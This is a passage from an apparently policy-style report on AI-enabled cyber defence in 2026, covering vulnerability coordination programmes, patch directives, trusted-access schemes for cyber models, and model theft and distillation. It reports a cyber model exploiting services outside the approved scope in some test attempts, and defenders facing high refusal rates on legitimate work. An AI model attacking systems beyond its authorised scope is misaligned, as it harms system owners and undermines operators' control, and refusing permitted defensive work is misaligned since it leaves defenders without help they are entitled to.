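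Moussouris doubts that Gold Eagle can prevent much duplicate scanning, because researchers outside it will keep scanning whatever they like. She told Cybersecurity Dive that a more realistic gain would be for government agencies to stop duplicating one another's work. Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security company Chainguard, thinks that validation is also no longer needed, since organisations that use Mythos and similar models have become better at recognising false reports. That may be true of large companies, but the volunteers who secure open-source software have to read false reports too. In March, Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reported that AI agents were flooding these volunteers with reports that lacked specific details or real errors.

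The government can help organisations decide which flaws to fix first because it knows things a software company doesn't, such as which systems foreign spies are trying to enter. It knows less about each organisation's own network. Moussouris points out that no single patch order is right for a hospital, a bank and a federal agency. Gold Eagle could tell all three that attackers are interested in a flaw and let each decide when to patch it. Specialists supported this kind of help most, especially when it comes with advice for operators who cannot install the patch.

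The order gives no reason for putting the Treasury in charge, but the department was already involved. Large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, and Bessent had brought their leaders together with those of the AI developers. The May letter cites press reports that in April he had warned bank chiefs about Anthropic's models and that CISA had no access to Mythos. The Treasury therefore had the contacts and the attention of the White House while CISA was losing staff. But its contacts are with banks, and most of the work involves programmers and security researchers. Moussouris says that these people have trusted the Carnegie Mellon centre for decades and have working relationships with CISA, but have no such ties to the Treasury.

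Alex Stamos, now security chief at Corridor, which sells security for AI-written code, sees no need for Gold Eagle and would rebuild CISA instead. The private sector has its own schemes: the Linux Foundation's Akrites, Chainguard's Athena, and Lightwell from IBM and Red Hat. Stamos and Lorenc both work for companies in this market, but the overlap they describe is easy to check, since a researcher who finds a flaw in free software in December 2026 can report it to the maintainer, to CISA or to several competing coordinators.

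A central store of unpatched flaws would also be very useful to an attacker. Moussouris calls it a "bug jackpot", and the agencies involved have had security failures. She writes that CISA left access keys to its cloud systems in a public code repository for six months. Bracken (2026) reported on 1 December, in *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*, that bank regulators had faced questions in Congress after a breach of a Treasury system. No public evidence connects that breach to Gold Eagle, whose reports go to Carnegie Mellon, but companies may well consider it before reporting a flaw they have not fixed.

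The scheme also depends on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about threats. The law was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it, and a White House official said in July that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without it. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* suggests that contracts with the clearinghouse could replace some of this protection.

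The July announcement said that Gold Eagle had begun receiving and ranking flaws. The administration does not appear to have published since then how many reports the programme has received, how many were real or how many led to a patch. Moussouris had advised measuring repair times from the start, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the programme had helped. She also warned that the Carnegie Mellon centre has too few analysts for a programme of this size, so reports could wait weeks or months in a new queue, although Gold Eagle was meant to shorten the existing one.

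### Deadlines for federal agencies

The government has more power over its own computers. On 10 June, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which tells civilian federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws quickly and lets them put off the rest. HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive* lists the four criteria:

- whether an attacker can reach the affected system
- whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities
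- whether an attacker can automate the exploit
- how much control a successful attack gives

If a flaw meets all four, the agency has three days to fix it and must check whether someone has already broken in, according to CyberScoop. VPN Central's *CISA Requires Federal Agencies to Patch Highest-Risk Vulnerabilities*, a weaker source, gives deadlines of 14 and 60 days for less serious combinations and says the lowest risks can wait for the next scheduled upgrade. ExecutiveGov reports that agencies had 180 days to meet the new deadlines, which would be until about 7 December.

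This kind of sorting, which was needed in the invented example, frees time for urgent work. But a flaw that a model found last week and nobody has exploited cannot meet all four of the directive's criteria, so an agency may have longer than three days to fix it. An attacker with a similar model could find the same flaw in that time.

Agencies also have to be able to meet the deadlines. A security specialist quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* said that agencies were already missing deadlines for the catalogue's more than 1,600 entries, and that coordination "does not create the engineers, maintenance windows or vendor resources" that repairs need. Organisations in general have been getting slower. According to Tenable, a security company that cites Verizon's annual report on breaches, they fully fixed a smaller share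 of known exploited flaws in 2025 than in 2024, when they fixed 38%.

The European Union puts more of the duty on manufacturers. Since September 2026, its Cyber Resilience Act has required them to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. From December 2027 they must also supply security updates for as long as they support a product. Moussouris wants American governments to consider making software companies liable for flaws, because she thinks voluntary investment has not been enough. Liability would give companies a reason to hire people to fix flaws, which neither Gold Eagle nor the directive does.

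### The PHP flaws of October

PHP is a programming language that runs on the servers of a large share of the world's websites. In October 2026, governments and companies took websites offline while they patched serious flaws in PHP that had existed for decades before AI found them. The 30 October edition of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that details of one flaw leaked onto a discussion site a day before the planned announcement. According to the internet company Akamai, a researcher then published a reconstruction of the flaw before there was a patch, and attackers first tried to exploit it before most administrators knew about it.

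Coordinated disclosure is voluntary. Everyone who receives an early warning has to keep it secret, even though publishing first brings attention and customers. Leaks happened before AI. In 2018, details of two processor flaws, Meltdown and Spectre, came out six days before the end of a six-month period of secrecy. A leak does more harm when a model can turn a description into a working exploit within hours. Akamai advises sending out protections first, warning customers privately and publishing only after the official announcement.

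It is still unclear how dangerous the PHP flaw was. At the end of October, researchers were still struggling to demonstrate a complete attack. On 17 November, senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds discussed the case first in a letter to Jay Clayton, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), and cited a CNN report that the vulnerability could affect up to 70% of websites. That figure measures how widely the software is used, not how many sites an attacker could have entered. The owners who shut down their sites had to decide without knowing how serious the danger was, and closing a site for a day may have been reasonable even if the flaw proves hard to exploit.

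Cantwell and Rounds asked Clayton's group to bring AI developers, infrastructure operators and federal agencies together to find and fix flaws with AI, and to protect exposed systems until permanent fixes are ready. They also asked for these participants to work on securing the AI agents that do this work, because the agents can introduce new flaws or exceed their instructions. The senators also proposed a national "grand challenge" to show that AI can shorten the time between the discovery of a critical flaw and effective protection, with NIST measuring the results.

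A measure that includes whether patches are installed would be better than the number of flaws found. In August 2025 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, finished a contest in which the finalists' AI systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them. The contest did not test whether a hospital could install the patches. The senators wrote that the country lacked "a coordinated national strategy" but did not mention Gold Eagle, which was then four months old.

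*Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems* (Greig and Smalley, 2026) reports that Clayton had not responded to the senators' letter by the next day. On the day they wrote, however, he said on television that banks, technology companies and airlines had suffered outages because they were taking systems down to patch them and some were "not coming back as expected". Anne Neuberger has offered the same explanation for November's outages. Clayton is a serving official with access to more information, but he too gave no technical evidence. If he is right, a state that demands faster patching should also help organisations test patches and restore systems that fail.

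### A flaw in the mathematics

Cryptography scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. On 2 December 2026, ONCD, the NSA and CISA said in a joint statement that American AI developers had recently disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography now in use. The Paypers reports that the statement does not name the affected systems. The agencies and the companies had assessed the discoveries together and concluded that they did not present "an immediate and widespread threat".

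The same day, the NSA told the agencies that run national security systems to upgrade them, and to isolate and monitor whatever they could not fix at once. The NSA called the discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The two assessments are compatible if the danger is serious but some way off. Outsiders cannot judge that without knowing which systems are affected.

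The agencies want a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. This is much harder than patching one company's program, because a weakness in a cryptographic method affects every product that uses it, and both ends of a connection have to change before they can use a new method. Upgrading also doesn't protect data that spies have already copied and stored in the hope of reading it later.

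Post-quantum encryption, the replacement, may have weaknesses too. On 30 November Anthropic said it had discovered a method that quantum computers could use against it. A group of specialists that reviews such research considers these threats largely hypothetical for now. Organisations would still do well to buy systems that let them change the encryption method again without replacing the equipment.

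Secrecy is easier to justify here than for an ordinary flaw with a patch ready, because naming the affected systems would help attackers until they are upgraded. But a hospital that does not know which of its systems are weak cannot decide what to replace first. The agencies said they were working with companies in critical sectors, so some of those companies probably know more than the public.

### Keep a flaw or disclose it?

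The NSA, which spies as well as defends, might have preferred to keep a discovery like this to itself. For ordinary software flaws, the US government decides whether to disclose them or keep them secret through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose current rules it published in 2017. When an agency learns of a flaw that is not public, it submits the flaw to a secretariat at the NSA, which notifies the other participating agencies. These include the Treasury, the CIA and the departments of Justice, Commerce and Homeland Security. Any agency that disagrees with the proposed decision has about a week to say so. If the agencies cannot agree, their representatives vote.

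When US agencies decide whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret, they consider how many people use the software, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how useful it would be for intelligence or law enforcement. The rules favour disclosure in most cases, and the agencies must review each flaw they keep at least once a year. The rules allow exceptions, for example when a foreign partner told the United States about the flaw on condition that it stay secret. In the 2023 fiscal year the government disclosed 39 flaws, including 10 from earlier years, but the number it kept is secret.

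Who sees a flaw first matters more under Gold Eagle. The Treasury must consult the NSA's director, among other officials, and the voluntary framework lets the government test new models before other partners get them. The NSA could therefore learn of flaws in American software before the companies that make it do. The House members asked in May whether the equities process needed to change for flaws found by AI. Neither the Federal Register text of the order nor the July announcement addresses that question.

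There are good reasons to show the NSA such flaws early. Its analysts may recognise one that a foreign service is already using, which would make the repair urgent. They can protect military networks while the maker prepares a patch, and they can judge whether an exploit would work against a real target. The agency has also disclosed flaws it could have exploited, as in January 2020, when it told Microsoft about a serious weakness in how Windows checks digital certificates. Some secret access also protects the public, for instance when the agency uses it to discover an attack that an adversary is planning.

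The main argument against having an agency that also hacks handle reports of flaws is that it has a reason to delay passing them on. The NSA used the EternalBlue exploit for years and told Microsoft about the underlying flaw only when the exploit was about to leak. Many companies and researchers, especially foreign ones, would also stop reporting flaws to a clearinghouse if they thought it supplied American spies. Since 2021 China has required makers of network products to report flaws to a ministry within 48 hours, and researchers at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, found that the ministry passes them on to bodies that work with Chinese intelligence.

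How quickly others find the same flaw affects whether an agency should disclose it or keep it secret. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation estimated that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7% of a stockpile of zero-days in a year. A flaw that an agency keeps secret would therefore have about a 94% chance of remaining undisclosed after a year. If AI models raised the rate to a hypothetical 10% a month, that chance would fall to about 28%. The RAND estimate also leaves out rivals who found a flaw and kept quiet, so the 94% figure overstates the chance that nobody else knows about it.

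When others rediscover flaws faster, a flaw that a government keeps secret becomes less useful, because it will probably stop working sooner. Keeping it secret also becomes riskier for the public, though how much riskier depends on who finds the flaw next. Another defender would report it to the maker a little late, with little harm done, but a criminal would use it to hurt people in an attack that the government could have prevented. Agencies cannot know who will find it next, but open-weight models have been months behind the best closed ones.

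Kuntz and Williams, in CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, conclude that the government should not keep secret any flaw it discovers while reviewing a new model. They argue that China can probably find the same flaws within months, so the United States should use its lead to fix them. An intelligence officer could reply that a few months of access may be enough for an important operation. A model can also find a replacement when a flaw stops working, but that means the agency loses less by disclosing the old one.

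The case for disclosure is strongest for software that Americans depend on, which is most of what Gold Eagle handles. It is weak for a program that only a foreign military uses, because repairing it would protect nobody at home. For widely used software, the government could get most of the benefit of the NSA's knowledge by sending each report to the agency and the software's maker at the same time. The NSA could still say which flaws are urgent, but could not delay the repair. In Britain, GCHQ decides whether to disclose a flaw, but the conflict is limited because the head of its defensive arm, the NCSC, chairs the committee that handles the hardest cases.

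The number of flaws is also a problem. Officials from many departments may be able to discuss a few dozen flaws a year, but not the thousands that Anthropic says Mythos found. The work would be manageable if the state disclosed flaws by default and officials debated a flaw only when an agency asked for an exception.

### Volunteers and old machines

Much of the software that everyone depends on is open source, meaning anyone may read, use and change its code. Volunteers maintain most of it, and they still have to check any patch that a model drafts. Recruiting more helpers does not immediately solve this problem, because a new helper may be an attacker. One attacker spent about two years helping the overworked maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression tool, and used the trust this earned to insert a back door, which was discovered in 2024.

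Money would let maintainers spend more hours on repairs, which would raise the 600 in the invented example. Kuntz and Williams want Congress and technology companies to provide it through an independent organisation, so that the projects keep their autonomy. Moussouris would require companies that sell closed software to give a share of their profits to the open-source projects they use. Germany has paid for such work since 2022 through its Sovereign Tech Fund. The House members also asked for maintainers to get free or cheap access to frontier models, which would help them draft and test patches but could also bring in more reports.

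Some equipment will never get a patch. The maker may have gone out of business, or a water company may be unable to stop a pump controller long enough to update it. Even when a fix exists, owners may have to wait for it. The October edition of Hackaday's column that covered the PHP leak also describes a 16-year-old flaw in code that nearly every maker of computer firmware builds on. Firmware starts a computer before its operating system loads. Each maker has to adapt the fix for its own products before owners can install it.

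Operators can still protect such equipment by disconnecting it from the internet, allowing connections only from a few known computers, switching off the vulnerable feature or watching the traffic for signs of an attack. The House members asked for federal help with temporary measures like these and with testing patches on old systems. A small utility may benefit more from an engineer's visit than from another ranked list of flaws.

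Isolation works only if the equipment can run without the office network, and managers may overestimate how well it can. In a 2026 SANS Institute survey of industrial security chiefs, summarised by Help Net Security, everyone who answered expected their plants to keep running if attackers took over the ordinary computers. 38% thought they could continue indefinitely on isolated control systems, and 62% expected to manage by hand for a time. Their engineers were less sure. A utility can test whether its plant would keep running by disconnecting the office network for a day, at a time it chooses.

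## Who should get the strongest models for defence, and who decides?

Developers try to let defenders use their models' hacking skills without also helping attackers. Their main method is trusted access, which gives a model's full cyber capabilities only to vetted defenders. Anthropic and OpenAI run the best-known programmes. Each company decides whom to admit, though the US government can influence the choice.

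### How a defender gets access

To join Daybreak, OpenAI's programme, companies and individual researchers must apply, prove their identity and sign legal statements about how they will use the models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of access, Blue and Red, which differ in how much the models refuse.

For ordinary users, separate screening software blocks requests that look like hacking, and the model itself is trained to refuse some of those that get through. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had run into high refusal rates at all the leading developers. Daybreak Blue removes the screening software for people who review code, study malware or check that a patch works. Daybreak Red provides models that OpenAI has trained to refuse less, for people who write exploits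 or stage mock attacks on clients who have agreed to them.

Red access allows far more than Blue access. OpenAI tested its models on advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Red model OpenAI released in August, completed 95.0%. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* notes that it could not verify these figures, but wrongly presents them as the share of a defender's usual requests that each model accepts, when OpenAI chose requests that its models tend to refuse. The test also measures whether a model will comply more than how skilled it is. When OpenAI scored the models on finding and reporting vulnerabilities, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI attributes to shorter reports.

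OpenAI monitors how approved customers use the models. Since 1 September it has required individual account holders to log in with a hardware security key, a small device that prevents someone from logging in with a stolen password alone. It also encourages customers to let an automatic reviewer check an agent's riskier actions before the agent takes them. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released to some Red customers in November, checks in with the company more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

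Checking a user's identity doesn't show what they will do with an exploit. Monitoring their requests may not show it either, because a hired tester and a criminal may type the same request and differ only in whether the target's owner agreed. A developer could ask the owner to confirm, which would slow the work down but catch some lies.

Honest users can also do harm if their agent attacks the wrong system. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6-Cyber exploited a service outside the approved scope about once in 18 attempts. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) gives figures for GPT-6 Cyber that work out to about once in 1,400 attempts, and reports no cases when the model also had the instructions that OpenAI adds for customers. Without those instructions, a customer who made 10,000 attempts would still expect about seven such mistakes at that rate.

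Many organisations benefit from Daybreak without joining it. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists security and consulting firms, including Cisco, CrowdStrike and Accenture, that use the models on behalf of customers who have no direct access. OpenAI then has to vet only the firms. A hospital can rely on a firm's specialists instead of employing its own, provided it can afford the firm's services.

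### Glasswing and Daybreak compared

Anthropic began with fewer partners and chose them by how much damage an attack on their software could do. About 50 organisations had Mythos Preview in spring 2026. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare organisations. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

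OpenAI has given wider access. According to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), thousands of people in 2,000 "approved organizations and workspaces" were using Daybreak by September. One organisation may have several workspaces, so the number of organisations could be well below 2,000. The table gives the companies' own claims.

| | Project Glasswing | Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Mythos Preview | General models (Blue), GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber (Red) |
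| Size | About 200 organisations (June) | 2,000 organisations and workspaces (September) |
| Support | Up to $100 million in usage credits | $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical help |
| Findings | More than 10,000 serious flaws in partners' software | 81 serious flaws in Firefox, exploits for 948 flaws in Linux |

Value The Markets' *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, a weak source, reports that Anthropic set aside about $4 million for open-source security. Both programmes also offer a lighter form of access. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, for example, gives security professionals access to its ordinary models with some safeguards turned off.

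The findings do not show which programme works better. Anthropic's total comes from dozens of companies that searched their own code, while OpenAI's figures come from its own work with a single model. Both companies' models have searched Firefox, but even those results are hard to compare. Mozilla, which makes the browser, fixed 271 flaws of all kinds found with Mythos Preview. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 more, all of them serious, in code already covered by the earlier search.

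Mozilla's fixes are good evidence because Mozilla has no reason to fix flaws that aren't real. Anthropic's count for open-source software is less certain. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview rated 6,202 flaws in more than 1,000 projects as serious. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of these and found that 91% were real but only 62% were serious. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

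In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the well-known security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) found the small number of patches suspicious and objected that Anthropic would not release the details and wanted people to trust it. Anthropic has a good reason to keep quiet about unfixed flaws, but it could let independent specialists examine a random sample in confidence. Schneier also denied, without giving evidence, that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. In UK AISI's tests that spring, Mythos did outperform other models at attacking simulated networks, which is a related but different skill.

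Reports also conflict on whether the flaws GPT-6 Cyber found in Linux had all been patched. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, writes that the owners had patched everything the model found. But ETV Bharat reports that OpenAI had sent maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches and was still working on other fixes. The second account is more plausible because AI-found flaws elsewhere have been patched slowly. The search reportedly cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 for each of the 948 exploits.

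### How long must the defenders' lead last?

Trusted access is a form of differential access, which means giving defenders a capability before attackers get it. In April 2026 OpenAI published a plan for spreading defensive tools widely among trusted users. VPN Central's *OpenAI releases five-point plan to strengthen AI-powered cyber defense* sums up the plan as "controlled acceleration", in which defenders gain new capabilities faster than attackers can adapt. This works only if defenders can repair the flaws they find before attackers catch up or get hold of the model.

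Suppose it takes one month to confirm a flaw, two months to write a patch and three months for most customers to install it. Customers would have only one month to install the patch if attackers get a similar model after four months, but nine months if attackers get one after a year.

Estimates of the real lead fall on both sides of six months. In June Frank Cilluffo, director of the McCrary Institute, a cybersecurity centre at Auburn University, estimated in *Director's note* that foreign adversaries would be able to use comparable models at scale in three to five months. Anthropic expected many other companies to match Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, and UK AISI measured a gap of four to seven months between leading closed and open-weight models. Anthropic also reports that serious flaws take two weeks on average to patch, but only 75 of 530 had been patched at the time, so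 that average probably leaves out most of the slow cases.

Defenders' lead also matters less once a patch is public, because attackers may be able to work out the flaw from the patch without the best model. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026) cites the security company CrowdStrike's finding that in the first half of 2026 attackers were using 88% of newly published demonstration exploits within 48 hours. Differential access therefore helps software companies most, because they can work on a flaw in private, and is less help to a hospital that needs three months to install the patch.

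Defenders' lead is useful even if it is too short for every repair, because attackers cannot use the flaws that are fixed in time. Software companies can also have a model check new code before they sell it, so customers do not have to rush to patch the flaws it finds. Anthropic says some Glasswing partners already do this.

### Leaks and theft

An outsider can use a restricted model by taking over an approved user's account. The Verge Today's *Openai daybreak security ai*, a weak source that appears to copy an article from The Verge, reports that at least a few unauthorised parties gained access to Mythos within weeks of its announcement. The risk grows with the number of users. If each approved organisation had a 0.1% chance a year of losing control of an account, the chance of at least one loss in a year would be about 18% with 200 organisations and 86% with 2,000. But a developer can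 close a stolen account once it notices, so a large programme with good monitoring may still be worth the risk.

Theft of the model's parameters would be much worse, because the developer could not monitor the thief or cut off access. More than half a year after Anthropic withheld Mythos, there is no public evidence that anyone has stolen the parameters of a restricted cyber model, but spies would try to keep a successful theft secret.

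Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in, by collecting large numbers of its answers and training another model on them. This is called distillation. OpenAI's *Security* page lists a report from 30 September on disrupting a coordinated distillation campaign. Refusals make cyber skills harder to copy this way, because rivals can't train on exploits the model refuses to write. Trusted access removes many of those refusals, so developers need to watch approved accounts for unusually broad collection of answers as well as for attacks.

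### The open letter of 27 August

On 27 August 2026, more than 100 organisations signed OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter that calls for a global effort to strengthen defences before AI-enabled attacks become much more common. The signatories included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, large security companies, and banks and card companies such as Citigroup and Visa. More than 150 organisations had signed by the following week.

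The signatories ask governments to coordinate defence locally, nationally and internationally, and to pay for it, starting with essential services that lack staff or money. They also want governments to speed up trusted access, especially for the companies that supply critical infrastructure, and to give hospitals, water utilities and local authorities capable models and practical help. Finally, they ask governments to "impose costs on attackers", but do not explain whether they mean arrests, sanctions or retaliation, which carry very different risks.

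The signatories want developers to provide access, "significant funding", training and direct support to defenders with few resources. They also want developers to make AI agents traceable to whoever is responsible for them, report flaws privately with tested fixes, and share credible threat assessments with governments and open-source maintainers.

Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* points out that the letter's signatories made no commitments and set no deadlines. They recommend measuring progress by how many organisations are protected and how quickly defenders contain attacks, but they set no target for either, so a government would find little in the letter to enforce.

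Another criticism concerns their motives. Most of the security companies that signed already sell AI products, and the developers sell the models those products use. John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo told SiliconANGLE that a developer that releases stronger models while warning of disaster looks "kind of like an arsonist selling fire extinguishers". He also thought the letter was too optimistic about old flaws, because repairs to industrial equipment are extremely slow.

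Gallagher still accepts the technical case for the warning, and the signatories are not the only ones making it. Nine days before the letter, the NSA, CISA and the FBI warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against industrial controllers of a kind found in water systems and factories. The comparison with an arsonist also leaves out other developers. If OpenAI stopped selling models tomorrow, attackers could still use open-weight models, and defenders would have fewer tools. But the leading developers help decide how quickly stronger models appear, so the charge against them is partly fair.

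OpenAI answered the complaint about money a week later. Its president, Greg Brockman, announced the $1 billion programme for essential services to 300 security leaders at the company's headquarters, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). OpenAI had previously offered $10 million in credits for defensive work. It wants defenders to use the new money within six months, or by about March 2027.

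Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* describes the $1 billion as credit for OpenAI's own products. The programme will probably cost OpenAI less than that, because serving a customer normally costs less than the list price. It may also make utilities dependent on one supplier. A utility that could not otherwise afford the models still benefits, but it could reasonably ask before signing up what it will pay when the credits run out.

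### Who is left out?

*AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026), from the security research firm IANS, reports that the letter had 116 signatories at the end of August. Wolfgang Goerlich, who advises IANS members, observed that none of the signatories was a hospital or water utility. The organisations the letter is meant to protect had therefore not publicly agreed that models were their greatest need.

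Some large utilities are in contact with OpenAI. A meeting in early September drew participants from 40 states and Washington, DC, who together serve more than half the US population. But a few big suppliers can account for most of that number, and most of the country's roughly 50,000 community water systems are small.

Small operators can apply for subsidised access, but OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* warns that applying does not guarantee funding or access to a model. Even a successful applicant may have nobody to use the model. Summer Craze Fowler, another IANS adviser, asked who at a local water company would build the controls that an unpredictable AI system needs. OpenAI has started a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which supports thousands of public bodies, to train a first group of public-sector and water-system defenders.

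Organisations with almost no security staff could sensibly start by using a model to sort the patches already waiting to be installed, which doesn't require the strongest model. The signatories recommend cheaper models for most work and frontier models for the hardest problems. A small utility that runs other companies' software also benefits when Anthropic gives Mythos to the companies that write that software, but those companies can't fix the utility's own weak passwords or badly configured connections.

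The Vanguard USA, relaying TechCrunch, reports that some independent researchers feel the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI's results support this concern. In a test of remote exploits, GPT-6 Astra with Blue access refused every task, while GPT-6 Cyber completed 95%. Researchers with no employer to vouch for them are harder to vet for Red, yet they often find flaws that no company pays anyone to look for. A university or an established disclosure centre could vouch for them instead.

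### Which other governments have access?

Governments without a frontier developer of their own need an American company's consent to use the strongest models. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, from November, lists the European agencies that have received the company's cyber models: the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and the national agencies of France, Germany and Poland. Ukraine's digital ministry uses Daybreak to protect civilian infrastructure, and NATO's communications agency uses OpenAI's models to defend the alliance's networks.

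OpenAI reports useful results. ENISA found four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and the software's makers have fixed all four. Poland's incident response team found six in the operating system of MikroTik routers, and confirmed that the fixes stopped attacks it had already observed. ENISA and its sister team for the EU institutions also used several models to review 27 software projects. Maintainers assessed 88 of the suspected flaws from this review and confirmed 95% of them. These results are good evidence that a skilled agency can use such models well, but they don't show how much OpenAI's models contributed.

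The EU's access to Anthropic's models came more slowly. Claw Times, a weak source, reports that OpenAI gave EU institutions a preview of an earlier cyber model in May and that Anthropic had not done the same. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries*, in June ENISA was due to receive Mythos Preview but was still negotiating terms with Anthropic. Anthropic did not name its new partners' countries, so its announcement does not show which allied governments benefited.

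Britain has had early access to models for testing through UK AISI, but that does not permit it to use them on the health service's software. OpenAI's November announcement does not name a British or Japanese agency as a Daybreak user, but it deals mainly with NATO and continental Europe, so either country may have access through another arrangement.

The US government can also overrule a developer, as it did in June when it made Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to two models. An ally that relies on one American model for its defence therefore risks losing access at short notice. It could keep an open-weight model in reserve, which would probably be some months behind, but neither the US government nor the developer could switch it off.

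### Should developers choose the defenders?

Developers are well placed to make the final decision on each account because they see how people use their models and can close an account within minutes. But they also have commercial interests, and may prefer partners who will sell more of their products. Their choices affect competition between security firms, since a firm with Red access can offer its customers work that an excluded competitor cannot.

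Officials know more than developers about which power stations and hospitals a region cannot do without. The June order already lets them help choose the first trusted partners if a developer agrees. But if officials made the whole decision, a government could use access to reward friends or put pressure on an ally. Developers and governments could prevent some of this abuse by publishing the admission criteria together and giving rejected applicants a reason and a way to appeal. The developer could still suspend an account immediately if it saw signs of misuse.

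### What the state can supply

Governments can make access easier for public bodies by negotiating for all of them at once. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) describes an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the US federal government. From October 2026 to the end of 2028, every verified federal, state, local or tribal government body qualifies for Daybreak Blue at half the commercial price. Red requires a separate request and costs the full price. A city-run water utility may qualify, but a private one would have to apply to OpenAI's other programme.

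Discounts on models don't cover the cost of the staff needed to use them. Fowler proposes an "AI Defense Corps" of trained defenders, along with subsidised tools. Public money would probably do more good if spent on these defenders than on further discounts, since developers already offer free credits but have little reason to pay for engineers who might recommend a competitor. If a government does pay for models, it could give operators vouchers to spend with any approved supplier.

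Agencies need government-controlled computers for secret work because they cannot send classified data to an ordinary commercial service. Chris Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked congressional leaders in May for "strategic compute", a permanent supply of chips, data centres, power and staff for running frontier models. He gave the example of Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which could run an OpenAI model for national security research because the machine was already there. Lehane also cited a New York Times report that the White House had approved $9 billion to help spy agencies catch up on AI.

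He compared such a supply to the US oil reserve, while accepting that the two differ. Oil keeps for decades, but an AI chip can fall well behind newer ones in a few years, so the government would have to keep buying replacements. OpenAI would also benefit if the government had more computers to run its models on. Still, the government needs the supply, because an agency cannot build a secure data centre in the few months between one model and the next. It would make sense to buy machines that can run several developers' models and to use them every day, rather than keep them idle for an emergency.

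Governments can also help developers protect their models. According to Cilluffo, a national security memorandum that Trump issued in June directs agencies to buy and use advanced AI, and to work with "willing private-sector companies" on securing it. Sella Nevo and colleagues at the RAND Corporation concluded in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that developers would probably need government help to keep out the most capable states. Intelligence agencies can tell a company which foreign groups are targeting it and how they work, and can test its defences with methods private testers lack.

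A developer with weak security can decline because the arrangement is voluntary, and it may hesitate to show its networks to a spy agency. A written agreement could limit the agency to testing defences and forbid it from copying the model. The government could also refuse to buy from developers who fail an independent security test, which would give them a reason to cooperate without requiring a new law.

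## What could governments do during a large AI-enabled attack?

Better tools will not stop every attack, so governments also need a plan for when one succeeds. Suppose that early on a Monday, AI agents break into 40 hospitals and 15 water utilities in four US states. Nurses cannot open patient records, and utility operators cannot see what their pumps are doing. The agents run on an open-weight model, and whoever controls them has not asked for money. Part of this has already happened. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) mentions attacks on water and wastewater systems in several states in July.

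### Who notices, and who has to report?

Hospitals and utilities notice the attack first, but each sees only its own failure. A hospital's technicians may spend the morning looking for a broken server, and a small utility may have no one who can tell an attack from a fault. Only an organisation that hears from several victims, such as a security company with many customers, a state emergency office or CISA, can see the pattern. CISA has become less likely to hear about attacks early. Layoffs in October 2025 hit a team that contacted likely targets and showed them how to protect themselves, according to the Daily Herald's *The US has been cutting cyber defenses as AI boosts attacks*.

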